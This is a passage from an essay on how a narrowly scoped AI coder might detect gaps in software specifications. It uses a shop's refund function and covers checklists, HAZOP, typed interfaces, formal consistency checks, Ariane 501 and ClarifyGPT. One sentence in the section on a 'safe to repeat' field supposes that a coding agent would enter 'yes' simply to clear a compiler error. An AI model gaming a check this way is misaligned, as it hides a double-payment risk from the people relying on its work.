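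Stating the penalty for a wrong answer does not always make a model decline when it is unsure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and declining to answer scored zero. Under these rules, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), or about 99% when λ is 100. The models answered nearly every question, whatever the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models declined 91% of the time when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, compared with 20% when it did not. Once that option was offered, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference.

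Larger models may do better. Moon cites a study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that models' internal confidence affects whether they abstain. All of these experiments used exam or quiz questions, so they apply to software only by analogy.

Wang and colleagues also tried making the decision for the models by applying the λ/(1 + λ) threshold to the confidence each model had stated. On a very hard exam, this improved all ten models' scores under high penalties. Every score was still below zero, which is the score a model would get by never answering, because the models had overstated their confidence and applying the threshold for them didn't correct that.

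A company could do the same with a coder. The coder would report each gap with a category and a probability, and an ordinary program would look up the loss for that category, multiply it by the probability and decide whether to send the question. The coder would stay narrow and never weigh the effects of asking. For dangerous commands, Ji and colleagues propose something stricter, in which the operating system intercepts a mass deletion and requires outside confirmation, whatever the agent's purpose. Neither arrangement would protect the shop's accounts, because a coder that mentioned the receipt's wording at all would categorize it as text, with a loss of 1 euro.

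## Checklists

The coder would give more attention to the receipt's wording if the shop had it ask of every ticket, "Which other programs read this output?" It wouldn't have to know what accountants do or what a missed refund costs. It would only have to see that the answer is in neither the ticket nor the code, and pass the question on. A defender of the narrow coder can argue more generally that if people who understand consequences write enough good questions, a coder can find gaps by working through the list, without the model of purposes and consequences that the argument's third premise requires.

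### Questions for any control program

Safety engineers have worked on checklists of what a specification should include since the 1980s, beginning with a rule of logic. If a specification has a requirement for an input greater than 5, it also needs one for an input of 5 or less, and one for the case where no input arrives. *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989) calls a specification logically complete when its conditions together cover every possible case. It also points out that this achieves little by itself, since a specification with only two requirements can pass. If nobody has written down when an input should arrive, the rule won't make anyone think about late ones. The harder task was to work out which assumptions about the outside world a specification should always include.

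*Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) gives criteria for what a specification must cover in process-control software, which steers something physical, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant. The criteria are defined on an abstract state machine, a model in which the program is always in one of several states and an input can move it to another. *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) explains where the criteria came from. The researchers matched the parts of the state machine to the parts of a control loop, in which sensors measure a process, a controller determines the response, and actuators such as valves or motors carry it out. They then used basic control theory and the record of past accidents to develop criteria for each part. Startup and shutdown, for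 instance, have their own criteria because most accidents happen then or during a change between operating modes.

The result was a set of 26 formal criteria. Robyn Lutz, a software engineering researcher at JPL, put them into plain English, and Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues' *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems* has 16 questions in her wording. Five of them, slightly simplified, are:

- What does the program do if an input is outside the expected range?
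- What does it do if an expected input doesn't arrive? How long does it wait, when does it start counting, and after what point can a late input no longer change the result?
- What does it do if an input arrives when it shouldn't?
- What is the earliest moment at which it accepts an input, and when is the input too old to use?
- Does it compare the actual effects of its outputs with the predicted effects?

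The question about the earliest moment matches the flaw in Mars Polar Lander almost exactly, because the software specification set no earliest time for accepting a touchdown reading. The criteria were six years old when the team reviewed that code in 1997.

On the refund ticket, the question about out-of-range values leads the coder to consider a refund larger than the price paid. Comparing actual with predicted effects would lead the coder to look up the first payment at the gateway before resending the request, which would prevent most double refunds.

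### Guide words and the late reply

Chemical engineers use a method that generates questions instead of storing them in a list. HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability study", grew out of work at the British company ICI in the 1960s. A team takes one part of a plant at a time and states what should happen there, for example that coolant flows from the tank to the reactor. It then combines this intention with a fixed set of guide words, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". Each combination, such as "no flow" or "reverse flow", describes a deviation, and the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. Producing the deviations takes almost no thought, which makes the method attractive for a programmer confined to the specification.

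The intention for the refund function is that the program requests one refund from the gateway, and the gateway pays it and replies within 10 seconds.

| Guide word | Deviation | What the ticket provides |
|---|---|---|
| No | No reply arrives | A retry after 10 seconds |
| More | The refund is for more than the customer paid | Nothing |
| Less | The gateway pays only part of the amount | Nothing |
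| Reverse | The money comes back because the customer's card has expired | Nothing |
| Late | The reply arrives after 10 seconds | Nothing |

Suppose the refund is for 15 euros on a 40-euro order. A coder who takes "late" seriously has to write down what the program receives, and when:

1. At 0 seconds, the program sends the request.
2. At 2 seconds, the gateway pays 15 euros, but the network delays its reply.
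3. At 10 seconds, the program has heard nothing and sends the request again.
4. At 11 seconds, the first reply arrives: 15 euros refunded.
5. At 12 seconds, the second reply arrives: 15 euros refunded.

The program now holds two confirmations for one refund. The coder doesn't have to know what happened inside the gateway at 2 seconds, because the replies at 11 and 12 seconds reach the program's own interface. A consequence model that ends at the interface is therefore enough to expose the double payment, provided that something makes the coder consider a late reply. "No" wouldn't expose it, because if the first reply never arrives, the program sends a request, receives nothing, sends another request and receives one confirmation, so the retry looks like a success.

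"More" might even lead to the rule about a second approval. A coder who asks whether anything special applies to unusually large refunds could remind the ticket's author of the 500-euro limit. That would be partly luck, since the coder might just as easily consider only refunds that exceed the price.

### How well the lists work

Lutz had studied the errors such lists are meant to prevent. In a 1993 paper, which *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarises, she examined software errors found during the integration and testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She counted 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each, she looked for the fault in the program, the human mistake that led to it, and the weakness in the project that had made the mistake likely.

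Functions that were present but behaved wrongly made up 52% of the faults on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. Other faults were missing operations, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that came from a failure to recognise what the software had to do. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them. A list of questions about inputs, timing and limits seems well suited to finding errors like these.

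Lutz, Helmer and colleagues, in *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family*, mention an earlier comparison of the checklist with safety errors from integration and system testing, which found that the checklist did address causes of such errors. But this kind of comparison makes a checklist look more effective than it is, because anyone who already knows the error can pick out the question that would have exposed it. A reviewer working beforehand has to consider all the questions without knowing what the error is. The same applies to the lander.

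Their own study looked forward and came closer to the narrow coder's situation. Three analysts who were new to cockpit displays applied a longer version of the checklist, with 46 items, to the requirements for a family of such displays. They used 28 items on one component and five on a more complicated one, and raised 34 issues:

- Eleven led to updated requirements or domain descriptions.
- Nine were open questions for the development team. One was whether an icon should reappear once an error flag has cleared.
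- Eight had an answer elsewhere, in the design or in the requirements for neighbouring software.
- Six were the analysts' own misunderstandings or errors.

If the first two groups count as real gaps, 20 of the 34 questions were worth asking, a precision of 59%. That is a good result for newcomers. The study doesn't report recall, because nobody knew how many gaps the displays had. The analysts also had extensive documentation and quick answers from experts, and Lutz and colleagues write that all their techniques required substantial domain knowledge.

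Porter, Votta and Basili tested whether checklists help in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995). They put 48 graduate students in computer science into teams of three, and each team inspected two specifications. Some students searched however they liked, some used a checklist, and some followed a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. Students with a checklist found no more faults than those who searched however they liked, while students with scenarios found more than either group. Porter and Votta later got the same pattern of results with professional developers. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) repeated the experiment independently and found no advantage for scenarios.

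This counts against the idea that a list can replace understanding, although the students who searched freely could use whatever they already knew about software. A list may add little to that knowledge but still help a coder that would otherwise not look beyond the interface. The better performance of scenarios, as far as it holds up, suggests that it helps to tell readers what to do as well as what to look for. The HAZOP exercise above is closer to a scenario in this respect, because it has the coder write out a sequence of events.

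*Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a related task. The study used 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three evaluators agreed on which requirements failed which of seven standard quality criteria. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic then received the criteria with brief explanations, a description of the problem and an account of how the device would operate, and each judged the requirements 100 times.

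Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, found a median of 33% of the issues and raised false alarms on 11% of the sound entries. Since most entries were sound, about half of its flags were wrong. GPT-5 found 47% of the issues but raised false alarms on 24% of the sound entries. Newer models weren't reliably better, and GPT-5.5 found only 30%. On 20 much poorer requirements written by engineering students, GPT-5 found 61% of the issues with 3% false alarms, so obvious defects seem easier to find.

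Claude Opus 4.7's medians on the 13 requirements differ a good deal between criteria. The number of failures in the first column follows from the rates Shefa and colleagues report.

| Criterion | Requirements that fail it | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | 4 | 50% | 33% |
| Complete | 2 | 50% | 9% |
| Correct | 9 | 89% | 0% |
| Necessary | 1 | 100% | 17% |

A requirement is "correct" here if it accurately represents the need behind it. A reader can judge ambiguity largely from a requirement's wording, but has to compare the requirement with something else to judge correctness. The model typically found one of the nine incorrect requirements, even though it had a description of the problem to compare them with. This is fair evidence that putting correctness on a checklist doesn't make a model carry out the comparison. The figure for necessity is much weaker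 evidence than it looks, because it is based on a single requirement.

But "Is this requirement correct?" is a very abstract question. It doesn't specify what to compare with what, whereas "What if the reply arrives late?" describes a situation to work through. The study is therefore evidence against giving a model a list of abstract qualities to check, but it provides little evidence about lists of concrete questions.

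### Who does the noticing?

Even a perfect checklist would be open to a philosophical objection. Whoever wrote its questions had to understand what goes wrong in the world, so on this view the coder notices nothing and only applies what the author noticed.

The Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space programmes, compiled "100 Questions for Technical Review" from its bulletins about past failures. One of the questions, according to *lessons from mistakes*, is whether the analyst has inspected the actual hardware. It comes from a satellite that failed because the thermal model of its solar array omitted wiring harnesses that trapped heat. Inspecting the hardware would have revealed them. A reviewer can now ask the question without knowing about harnesses, because someone else traced the failure to its cause and recorded the lesson.

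The rejoinder correctly describes what happens, but it doesn't rescue the argument, which was about the coder. The division of labour always relied on other people to understand consequences, and the author of a checklist is one more of them. The coder's own model still ends at the interface. Accepting the rejoinder means accepting that a narrow coder can report any gap that a question on the list exposes. All that remains of the premise is that somebody, at some time, must have had a wider model.

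A checklist question is written before the ticket it is applied to, so someone has to connect the general question with the particular case. Some questions leave more of this work than others. If the question is whether a message could be late, the programmer can make the connection by following messages in and out of the program. JPL's *Software Requirements Checklist* includes a question about whether the requirements are consistent with the actual operating environment, such as the timing of the hardware and the order of events. This item identifies roughly where environments cause trouble, but whoever uses it still has to find out what the environment is like. A programmer confined to the specification therefore still has the original problem of noticing what it leaves out.

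The coder could forward such an item to the ticket's author unanswered, but it will probably help only if it is specific. "Which programs read the receipts?" may make the author think of something new, while "Does this fit the operating environment?" is about as vague as asking whether the ticket leaves anything out.

### Unforeseen gaps and outside facts

A checklist reflects what its writers had thought of at the time. By 2000 the 26 criteria had grown to nearly 60. Leveson writes that many of the additions concern how people interact with computers, including mode confusion, where an operator misjudges which mode a system is in. Someone relying on the 1991 criteria would have had little prompting to ask about these problems.

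Surprises seem to continue late into a project. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that people continue to discover requirements for spacecraft and similar systems after deployment. NASA (2023) compiled 55 serious software failures in aerospace and attributed 40% of the errors to absent code, which includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations the software couldn't handle. Omissions therefore remain common in a field that takes checklists seriously, but the figure doesn't show how many of them an existing question would have covered.

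A general question can cover a case its author never imagined. Jaffe and Leveson recount that British air traffic control adopted software written for the United States, whose designers hadn't considered zero longitude. The computer folded its map of Britain in two at the Greenwich meridian. The question "What does the program do if an input is outside the expected range?" covers this case, but someone would have had to ask it again when Britain adopted the software, because every longitude in the United States was within the range the designers had in mind.

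No general list can catch certain other gaps. Jaffe and Leveson separate internal completeness, which they try to secure, from external completeness, which depends on what the application is for. An autopilot may control the throttle as well as the wings and tail, but no rule about specifications can settle whether a particular one should. Similarly, none of the 16 questions in the checklist concerns who may approve a payment. The shop could add one after its first unauthorised refund, along with the question about programs that read the output. Its own list would then catch gaps 5 and 6, but probably only after each had occurred once.

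A list can make people overlook things. Leveson cites experiments in which people who received an incomplete representation of a problem did worse than people who received none, because they treated it as complete and failed to consider what the experimenters had left out. In one study, which used fault tree diagrams, both novices and experts made this mistake, although the experts could be expected to know the missing facts. A checklist could therefore be riskier for an experienced engineer, who may stop thinking once every box is ticked, than for a coder that never thinks about users. A company might do better to let its engineers look for gaps before it shows them the list.

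### Sixty questions about one refund

Lists also produce more questions than are worth asking. The refund function involves four messages: the call from customer service, the request to the gateway, the gateway's reply and the receipt. Applying five guide words to the amount, timing and content of each gives 60 deviations. If the coder asked about every one, at the invented price of 5 euros per question used earlier, it would spend 300 euros of its colleagues' time to find a double refund with an expected cost of 200 euros.

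The coder can reduce the number of questions without help. The ticket already covers a missing reply, some combinations make no sense, and a competent programmer can make others harmless in code. Ranking the rest requires an estimate of the loss each could cause, which the coder doesn't have. Developers can also train a model to favour kinds of question that have proved useful, but the knowledge of what matters then has to come from the training.

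Engineers who used the original criteria had similar trouble. They told Leveson and her colleagues that the criteria were very useful for finding important flaws but difficult to apply as a checklist. Leveson responded by building as many of the criteria as possible into the language engineers use to write specifications, so that the notation or an automatic check could enforce them.

To save experts time, Lutz and colleagues had analysts write each possible hazard as a pair, "what if" and "handled by", and fill in both halves themselves. An expert could then quickly confirm or correct the second halves. In one pair, data arrived faster than the software could take them, and the software handled this by ignoring the excess. The coder on the refund ticket could write "What if the gateway's reply arrives after the retry? Handled by: the program ignores the second confirmation", and whoever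 looks after the gateway would see that the customer has the money twice. If checking a pair costs 50 cents of an expert's time instead of 5 euros, all 60 cost 30 euros, and the coder doesn't have to rank them. The saving depends on the expert still reading carefully after 40 pairs.

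## Typed interfaces and formal completeness checks

A compiler checks the last item as thoroughly as the first, while a tired expert may not, so it makes sense to move questions out of documents and into the code, where a type system can require answers. A type labels a sort of value, such as a number, a date or a piece of text, and the compiler rejects a program that uses a value where its type doesn't fit, whether or not anyone suspected a mistake. If someone at the shop can express what the refund ticket leaves out as types, the compiler will report the omissions as errors and the coder won't have to notice them unaided.

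### Types for the refund function

The examples here are in Haskell, a programming language with strict types, and are slightly abridged. A sum type lists every form that a value can take. The gateway's reply could have three:

```haskell
data Reply = Paid Receipt | Refused Reason | NoReply

handle reply = case reply of
  Paid receipt   -> return receipt
  Refused reason -> throwIO (RefundFailed reason)
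```

The function returns the receipt if the gateway paid and raises an error if the gateway refused. It has no case for a missing reply, and the compiler's exhaustiveness check reports the omission if warnings are on.

The warning would remind a coder who had forgotten about timeouts. But the refund ticket's instruction for a timeout is to try again, so the coder adds a line that resends the request. The warning disappears, and the function can still pay the customer twice. The check confirms only that the code does something in each listed case. It would help more if the type's author had split `NoReply` into `NeverSent` and `MaybePaid`, because a coder who has to write a line for `MaybePaid` can hardly miss the risk of a double refund.

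A unit type keeps euros and cents apart:

```haskell
newtype Euros = Euros Rational
newtype Cents = Cents Integer

pay    :: OrderId -> Cents -> IO Reply
refund :: OrderId -> Euros -> IO Reply
refund order amount = pay order amount   -- rejected
```

The lines with `::` list what each function takes and produces. The compiler rejects the last line because `amount` is in euros and `pay` takes cents. It detects the mismatch only by comparing the names of the two types. But if the customer service software passes a plain number with no unit, the coder can guess and write `Cents amount`, and the compiler will accept it.

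A result type makes failure part of what a function returns:

```haskell
refund :: OrderId -> Euros -> IO (Either RefundError Receipt)
```

`Either` means that the result is an error or a receipt, never both, and the calling program has to allow for an error before it can use the receipt. The ticket's instruction to "always return a receipt" contradicts this line. The coder has to resolve the contradiction to write the line, but can do so without telling anyone.

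For a decision that the coder doesn't want to make, Haskell has typed holes. A name that begins with an underscore and has no definition marks a missing piece:

```haskell
payable :: Euros -> Euros -> Euros
payable amount left
  | amount <= left = amount
  | otherwise      = _aboveWhatIsLeft
```

By default the compiler rejects this program and reports that `_aboveWhatIsLeft` is missing and must have the type `Euros`. This is close to a proper escalation, since nobody can release the code until somebody fills the hole. But the coder has to notice the gap before leaving a hole for it, and the surrounding code limits what can fill it. The type `Euros` allows paying what is left but not refusing the refund, even though the shop may well prefer to refuse.

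None of this code touches the rule that refunds above 500 euros need a second approval. A different type for the payment function would:

```haskell
pay :: ApprovedRefund -> IO Reply
```

Suppose only the approvals team's code can create an `ApprovedRefund`, which it does after checking the 500-euro rule. A coder who has only an order number and an amount can't call `pay`, so they have to find out where approved refunds come from. They have then run into an external gap and asked the right question about it without thinking about company policy.

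| Gap in the ticket | What exposes it | What somebody has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Amount above the price | Exhaustiveness check or typed hole | Compare the amount with the price |
| Euros or cents | Unit types | Label the amounts on both sides of the call |
| Receipt or error | Result type | Require one for any function that can fail |
| Double refund | A `MaybePaid` case | Know that replies get lost |
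| Second approval | `ApprovedRefund` | Know the policy |
| Accounting program | A receipt type that both programs use | Know that the program reads receipts |

The shop doesn't have what the last row describes. If both programs used one receipt type with a field for the amount, renaming that field would stop the accounting program from compiling. But the accounting program searches the receipt's text, and the compiler doesn't check how that text is worded.

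Types can also make an interface look more settled than it is. UT Austin's *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of teaching slides, uses the example of a rate limiter, which stops clients from sending too many requests. Each client has a stock of tokens that refills up to a fixed capacity, and each request uses some. The interface has types for the time, the token cost and the decision, but no rule for a request that needs more tokens than the capacity. Six coding agents implemented a vague description of this limiter. When a request needed 10 tokens and the capacity was 5, five of the six implementations returned a finite waiting time, so a calling program would schedule a retry that could never succeed. The waiting time was wrong but still fit its type. In the slides' proposed procedure, an agent lists such cases and a person chooses what should happen before the choice is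 recorded in a new type with a `NeverRetry` form.

### A three-row table

Engineers who write a specification as a table of conditions and actions can check it for exhaustiveness before any code exists. Let a be the requested refund and r the amount left on the payment, both in euros.

| Row | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≤ r and a < 500 | Pay |
| 2 | a > 500 and a second person has approved | Pay |
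| 3 | a > r | Refuse |

Call the conditions C₁, C₂ and C₃. The table is complete, in Jaffe and Leveson's sense, if at least one of them always holds, and consistent if no two ever hold together:

C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ C₃ is always true

Cᵢ ∧ Cⱼ is always false, for any two different rows i and j

Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Rows 1 and 2 can't overlap, because no amount is both below and above 500, and neither can rows 1 and 3. But rows 2 and 3 can overlap. If someone has approved a 600-euro refund and only 100 euros are left on the payment, the table requires the program both to pay and to refuse.

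The table is also incomplete. Negating all three conditions leaves the cases where a ≤ r and either a is exactly 500, or a is above 500 and nobody has approved the refund. The gap at 500 looks like an oversight. The approval rule is meant for unapproved refunds, but the table doesn't specify whether the program should refuse them or hold them until somebody approves them. An automated checker can find all of these problems by logic alone.

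Some findings may not matter. If the screen on which managers approve refunds rejects any amount greater than what is left on the payment, for example, the overlap can't occur and the finding is a false positive. The checker can't rule it out unless someone adds the fact about the screen as a domain assumption.

A shorter table, "pay if a ≤ r, refuse if a > r", passes both tests. It also allows a 700-euro payment on one employee's word. The check covers only the distinctions in the table, and this table doesn't distinguish approved refunds from unapproved ones.

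### The A-7 and TCAS II

Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw ran checks like these on the requirements document for the flight program of the A-7, a US Navy aircraft (*Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, 1996). The document used SCR (Software Cost Reduction), a method of writing requirements as tables. A team of computer scientists and a team of the engineers who maintained the program had already reviewed it carefully.

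The tool checked 36 tables of conditions and reported 19 errors, of which 17 were real. The two false reports concerned combined settings of two input devices, about which the tool lacked information. Nine of the real errors were missing entries for the third value of a variable called "Slewing". Three more arose because the revised document had four steering phases where the old one had three, and nobody had updated the table.

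All 17 were missing cases. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that a reviewer can see an overlap in the table itself, but must know every value a variable can take to see a missing case. The A-7 document listed those values elsewhere, and for some variables it did not list them at all.

They also checked 700 rows that described when the program changes modes, and found 57 overlaps. In one, the program could go into either of two navigation modes if the Doppler radar came on at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees and certain other conditions held. A few of the overlaps were probably harmless, because the events involved may be impossible. All the checks together took about four minutes of computing time.

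This result is encouraging for a programmer confined to the specification, because the gaps were internal to it. A tool with no information about flying found them after reviewers who knew the aircraft well had missed them. Such checks have since become available in common engineering software. *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* describes them for Simulink's requirements tables, where they can reveal errors before anyone writes the program.

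Results were more mixed for TCAS II, the system that monitors the air around a passenger aircraft and directs it away from a collision. In *Completeness and Consistency Analysis of State-Based Requirements* (1996), Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson defined completeness and consistency for specifications written as state machines, where each transition between states has a condition. According to Heitmeyer and colleagues, Heimdahl and Leveson's tool found errors in the TCAS II specification that an extensive manual review had missed. The tool could also produce enormous numbers of false reports.

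Czerny and Heimdahl (1998), in *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements*, used a tool to compare the conditions under which TCAS II downgrades a nearby aircraft to ordinary traffic with those under which it declares the same aircraft a threat. The tool reported over four million ways in which both sets of conditions could hold at once, all of them false. It lacked the fact that whenever a certain input indicates that the other aircraft is reporting its altitude, the part of the specification that tracks altitude reports is in the state "Yes". After the researchers added this fact, the tool found no conflict. A more powerful program that constructs logical proofs had run for over a day on the original conditions without finishing, but took 45 seconds with the added fact.

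The researchers then analysed fourteen other pairs of conditions, and nine appeared to conflict. They checked these by hand and still thought the conflicts were real. The specification's maintainers disagreed. In their reading of the notation, a transition out of a higher-level state overrides one out of a lower-level state, so none of the nine could cause trouble.

A better logic engine removes some false reports. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, a later account of work on a large avionics specification, concludes that this often requires proof. But Czerny and Heimdahl point out that no technique can remove a false report caused by a missing fact about the environment. Somebody has to find that fact. A checker without facts about the environment can therefore miss external gaps and also report faults in sound specifications, and a programmer confined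 to the specification can't tell which reports are false without help.

### Five translations of one sentence

Most specifications are in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into logic before a tool can check them. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use the translation itself as a test. Their system, VERIMED, has a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) translate the same requirement five times, independently. It then uses a solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, to compare the results. Let A and B be two translations and C a set of background facts, such as that a flow rate is never negative. The translations agree if neither of these can hold:

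C ∧ A ∧ ¬B

C ∧ B ∧ ¬A

If the formulas can disagree, the solver produces an example, and VERIMED treats the disagreement as a sign that the sentence has more than one reading. This check resembles the two-programs test, applied to formulas.

Hall and Eiers applied it to 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood. One requirement set the limit for detecting air at 0.2 mL for a flow of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next set it at 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". Suppose A counts 200 as part of the lower range and B doesn't. A flow of exactly 200 mL/min with a limit of 0.3 mL satisfies B and violates A, so the solver returns it as an example.

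VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. The model then rewrote these, using the solver's examples as a guide, until all five translations agreed. This worked for all 12, but the model was choosing between readings when only the makers of the machine could know which was intended. In one case, the original requirement had a pump deliver anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version has it deliver "exactly the set rate", so the translations now agree, but the volume option is gone. VERIMED does show the rewritten text to a user for review, but the omission will be corrected only if the user notices it. It would be safer to ask the user about the solver's example before the model rewrites anything.

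Nobody compared the flags with human judgement, so the method's precision and recall are unknown. At least one flag seems to result from a difference in wording, because the rewriting only changed "put the machine in bypass" to "activate bypass mode".

Another of their experiments shows that a specification can be consistent and still wrong. The researchers put one fault at a time into the requirements, for instance by reversing what the machine should do when the dialysis fluid is colder than 33 °C. All 64 faulty specifications remained free of contradictions. VERIMED detected 63 of the faults, but only by comparing each faulty requirement with the correct original, which a coder given the faulty version would not have.

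### Ariane 501

A check may also detect a fault in good time and do no good. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996, after its software had recognised an error and responded as specified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs the events:

1. Two identical units measured the rocket's position and movement, one active and one as a backup. Both ran a calculation that converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one, which can't exceed 32,767.
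2. About 37 seconds into the flight, the number was too large. Each unit detected the error.
3. The specification required a unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down its processor. The backup did this first, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second.
4. The main computer received diagnostic data from the active unit, treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
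5. The rocket turned sharply, the air tore off its boosters, and it destroyed itself.

A result type would not have saved the rocket, because it would only have forced the programmers to write a line for numbers that don't fit, and the specification already defined what that line should do. The same thing happens on the refund ticket when the coder handles `NoReply` with a retry.

The instruction to shut down rested on the domain assumption that errors come from random hardware faults. If one unit breaks, it makes sense to switch it off and rely on the other. But both units ran the same software, so a software error stopped both, although the Inquiry Board observes that the hardware was healthy. The Board suggests that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates. The failed calculation had no use after lift-off, but was still running because a feature of the earlier Ariane 4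 had needed it.

The engineers had looked for conversions that could fail, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For the variable that failed, this reasoning was wrong on Ariane 5, which gains horizontal speed faster early in its flight than Ariane 4 did. The project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the units' requirements, so even a flawless check of the specification against itself could not have compared that trajectory with the 16-bit limit.

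Detecting an error is therefore different from reporting it to someone who can deal with it. At 37 seconds there was nobody to ask, so a useful question would have had to be put before launch to someone who knew the trajectory. A realistic test could have prompted that question. The Inquiry Board recounts that the project originally planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but decided in 1992 to replace them with software models.

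### Safe to repeat: yes or no

A defender of types can reply that a type only needs a place for the answer, not the answer itself. Suppose the shop's interfaces have a mandatory field, "safe to repeat: yes/no", and the compiler rejects any operation without it and any automatic retry of an operation marked "no". Whoever fills in the field can't overlook the question. The Inquiry Board similarly recommends that every mission-critical device have a mandatory declaration of the limits that result from how its makers built it. In the Board's view, such a declaration would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

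The reply succeeds if the right person fills in the field. An engineer who maintains the gateway knows that a repeated request can pay a refund twice, and so enters "no". Months later the coder writes the retry from the ticket, the compiler rejects it, and the coder asks what to do. A coder who sees nothing beyond the program's interface has then raised the double-refund problem, which is more than the argument against the narrow coder allows for.

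If the coder has to fill in the field, though, the original difficulty returns, because the right answer depends on what happens on the gateway's side. A coding agent that runs the compiler until nothing fails has an incentive to enter "yes", since that clears the error. The shop could make "no" the default, so that a coder who doesn't know the answer ends up with no retry. Some refunds would then fail when the network is slow, and staff would have to check them by hand, but that costs far less than paying customers twice. Better still, the field could accept "not known", making it a typed hole, and send the question to a named person.

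A yes-or-no entry can also be too coarse. Stripe doesn't promise to keep idempotency keys over a weekend, so a retry with the right key is safe after ten seconds but may not be on Monday. "Safe for all expected values: yes" would have been true of Ariane 4, and someone could easily have copied it across to Ariane 5. A number is better, because "valid up to 32,767" stays true when the rocket changes and anyone can compare it with the new trajectory. But even if the makers of the unit had declared their limit in full, no tool could have checked it until somebody also put the trajectory into the requirements.

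## Uncertainty estimates

An interface field that accepts "not known" helps only if the coder can tell when it doesn't know something. A language model can check this in an unusual way, by doing the same ticket ten times without remembering its earlier attempts. The ticket was presumably clear if the ten programs behave alike, and unclear if they don't. The coder only has to run its own programs and compare the results, so a programmer confined to the specification could do this without considering clerks or customers.

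### Ten versions of the refund function

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, turned this idea into a working method:

1. A language model writes test inputs for a request, and a simple program adds variations, for example by changing a number by 1 or repeating an item in a list.
2. The model writes several programs for the request, with some randomness so that they can differ.
3. All the programs run on the same inputs.
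4. If the outputs are identical, the method treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
5. If they differ, it groups the programs by behaviour, and the model compares one program from each group and writes questions about the differences.
6. The user's answers become part of the request, and the model writes a final program.

Given a request to sort a list, for instance, some programs may sort it in ascending order and others in descending order, so the method asks which order the user wants. On 427 short Python problems, it flagged 140 as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, and the share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. However, they could see tests with the expected outputs, so they were better prepared to answer than the author of a typical ticket.

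Entropy measures how evenly the programs divide into groups. If pᵢ is the share of programs in group i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose customer service passes the number 40 to the refund function, and the gateway counts in cents. Six of ten programs treat the number as euros and request 4,000 cents, while four treat it as cents and request 40. The entropy of this split is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or about 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two groups. According to *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), ClarifyGPT's rule amounts to asking whenever the entropy is above zero. ClarifyGPT would therefore ask about the unit, even if nothing in the ticket seemed odd to the coder.

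After a timeout, all ten programs send the request again because the ticket requires it, so all ten can pay the customer twice. Since they behave the same way, they form one group with a share of 1, the entropy is 0, and the method doesn't trigger a question. If the coder uses disagreement to estimate p, the chance that its guess is wrong, the estimate is zero, and the test p × L > c fails however large the loss L is.

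Suppose one of the ten programs did attach an idempotency key to its retry. It would return the same receipt as the others, so a comparison would reveal the difference only if it included the messages sent to the gateway. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble with code that returns no value. The refund function does return one, but its most important effect is a payment.

### Disagreement without a gap

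Programs can also disagree when the ticket is clear, because one of them has a bug. If nine programs round a refund correctly and the tenth doesn't, the entropy is 0.47 bits and the author receives a question that the ticket already answers. Two correct programs can differ in ways that don't matter. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) cites a finding that about 30% of programming contest problems have more than one correct output, even though their descriptions are more precise than most requests.

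Such false alarms are common. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ClarifyGPT with four newer models, and on average only 16.6% of its questions were about something actually missing from the task.

Raising the threshold from zero to half a bit would remove the question about rounding and keep the one about euros and cents. But it would also remove the question raised when one program differs from the other nine because it alone allows for a lost reply. A nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, whether the one program is right or wrong.

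### Agreement on a wrong default

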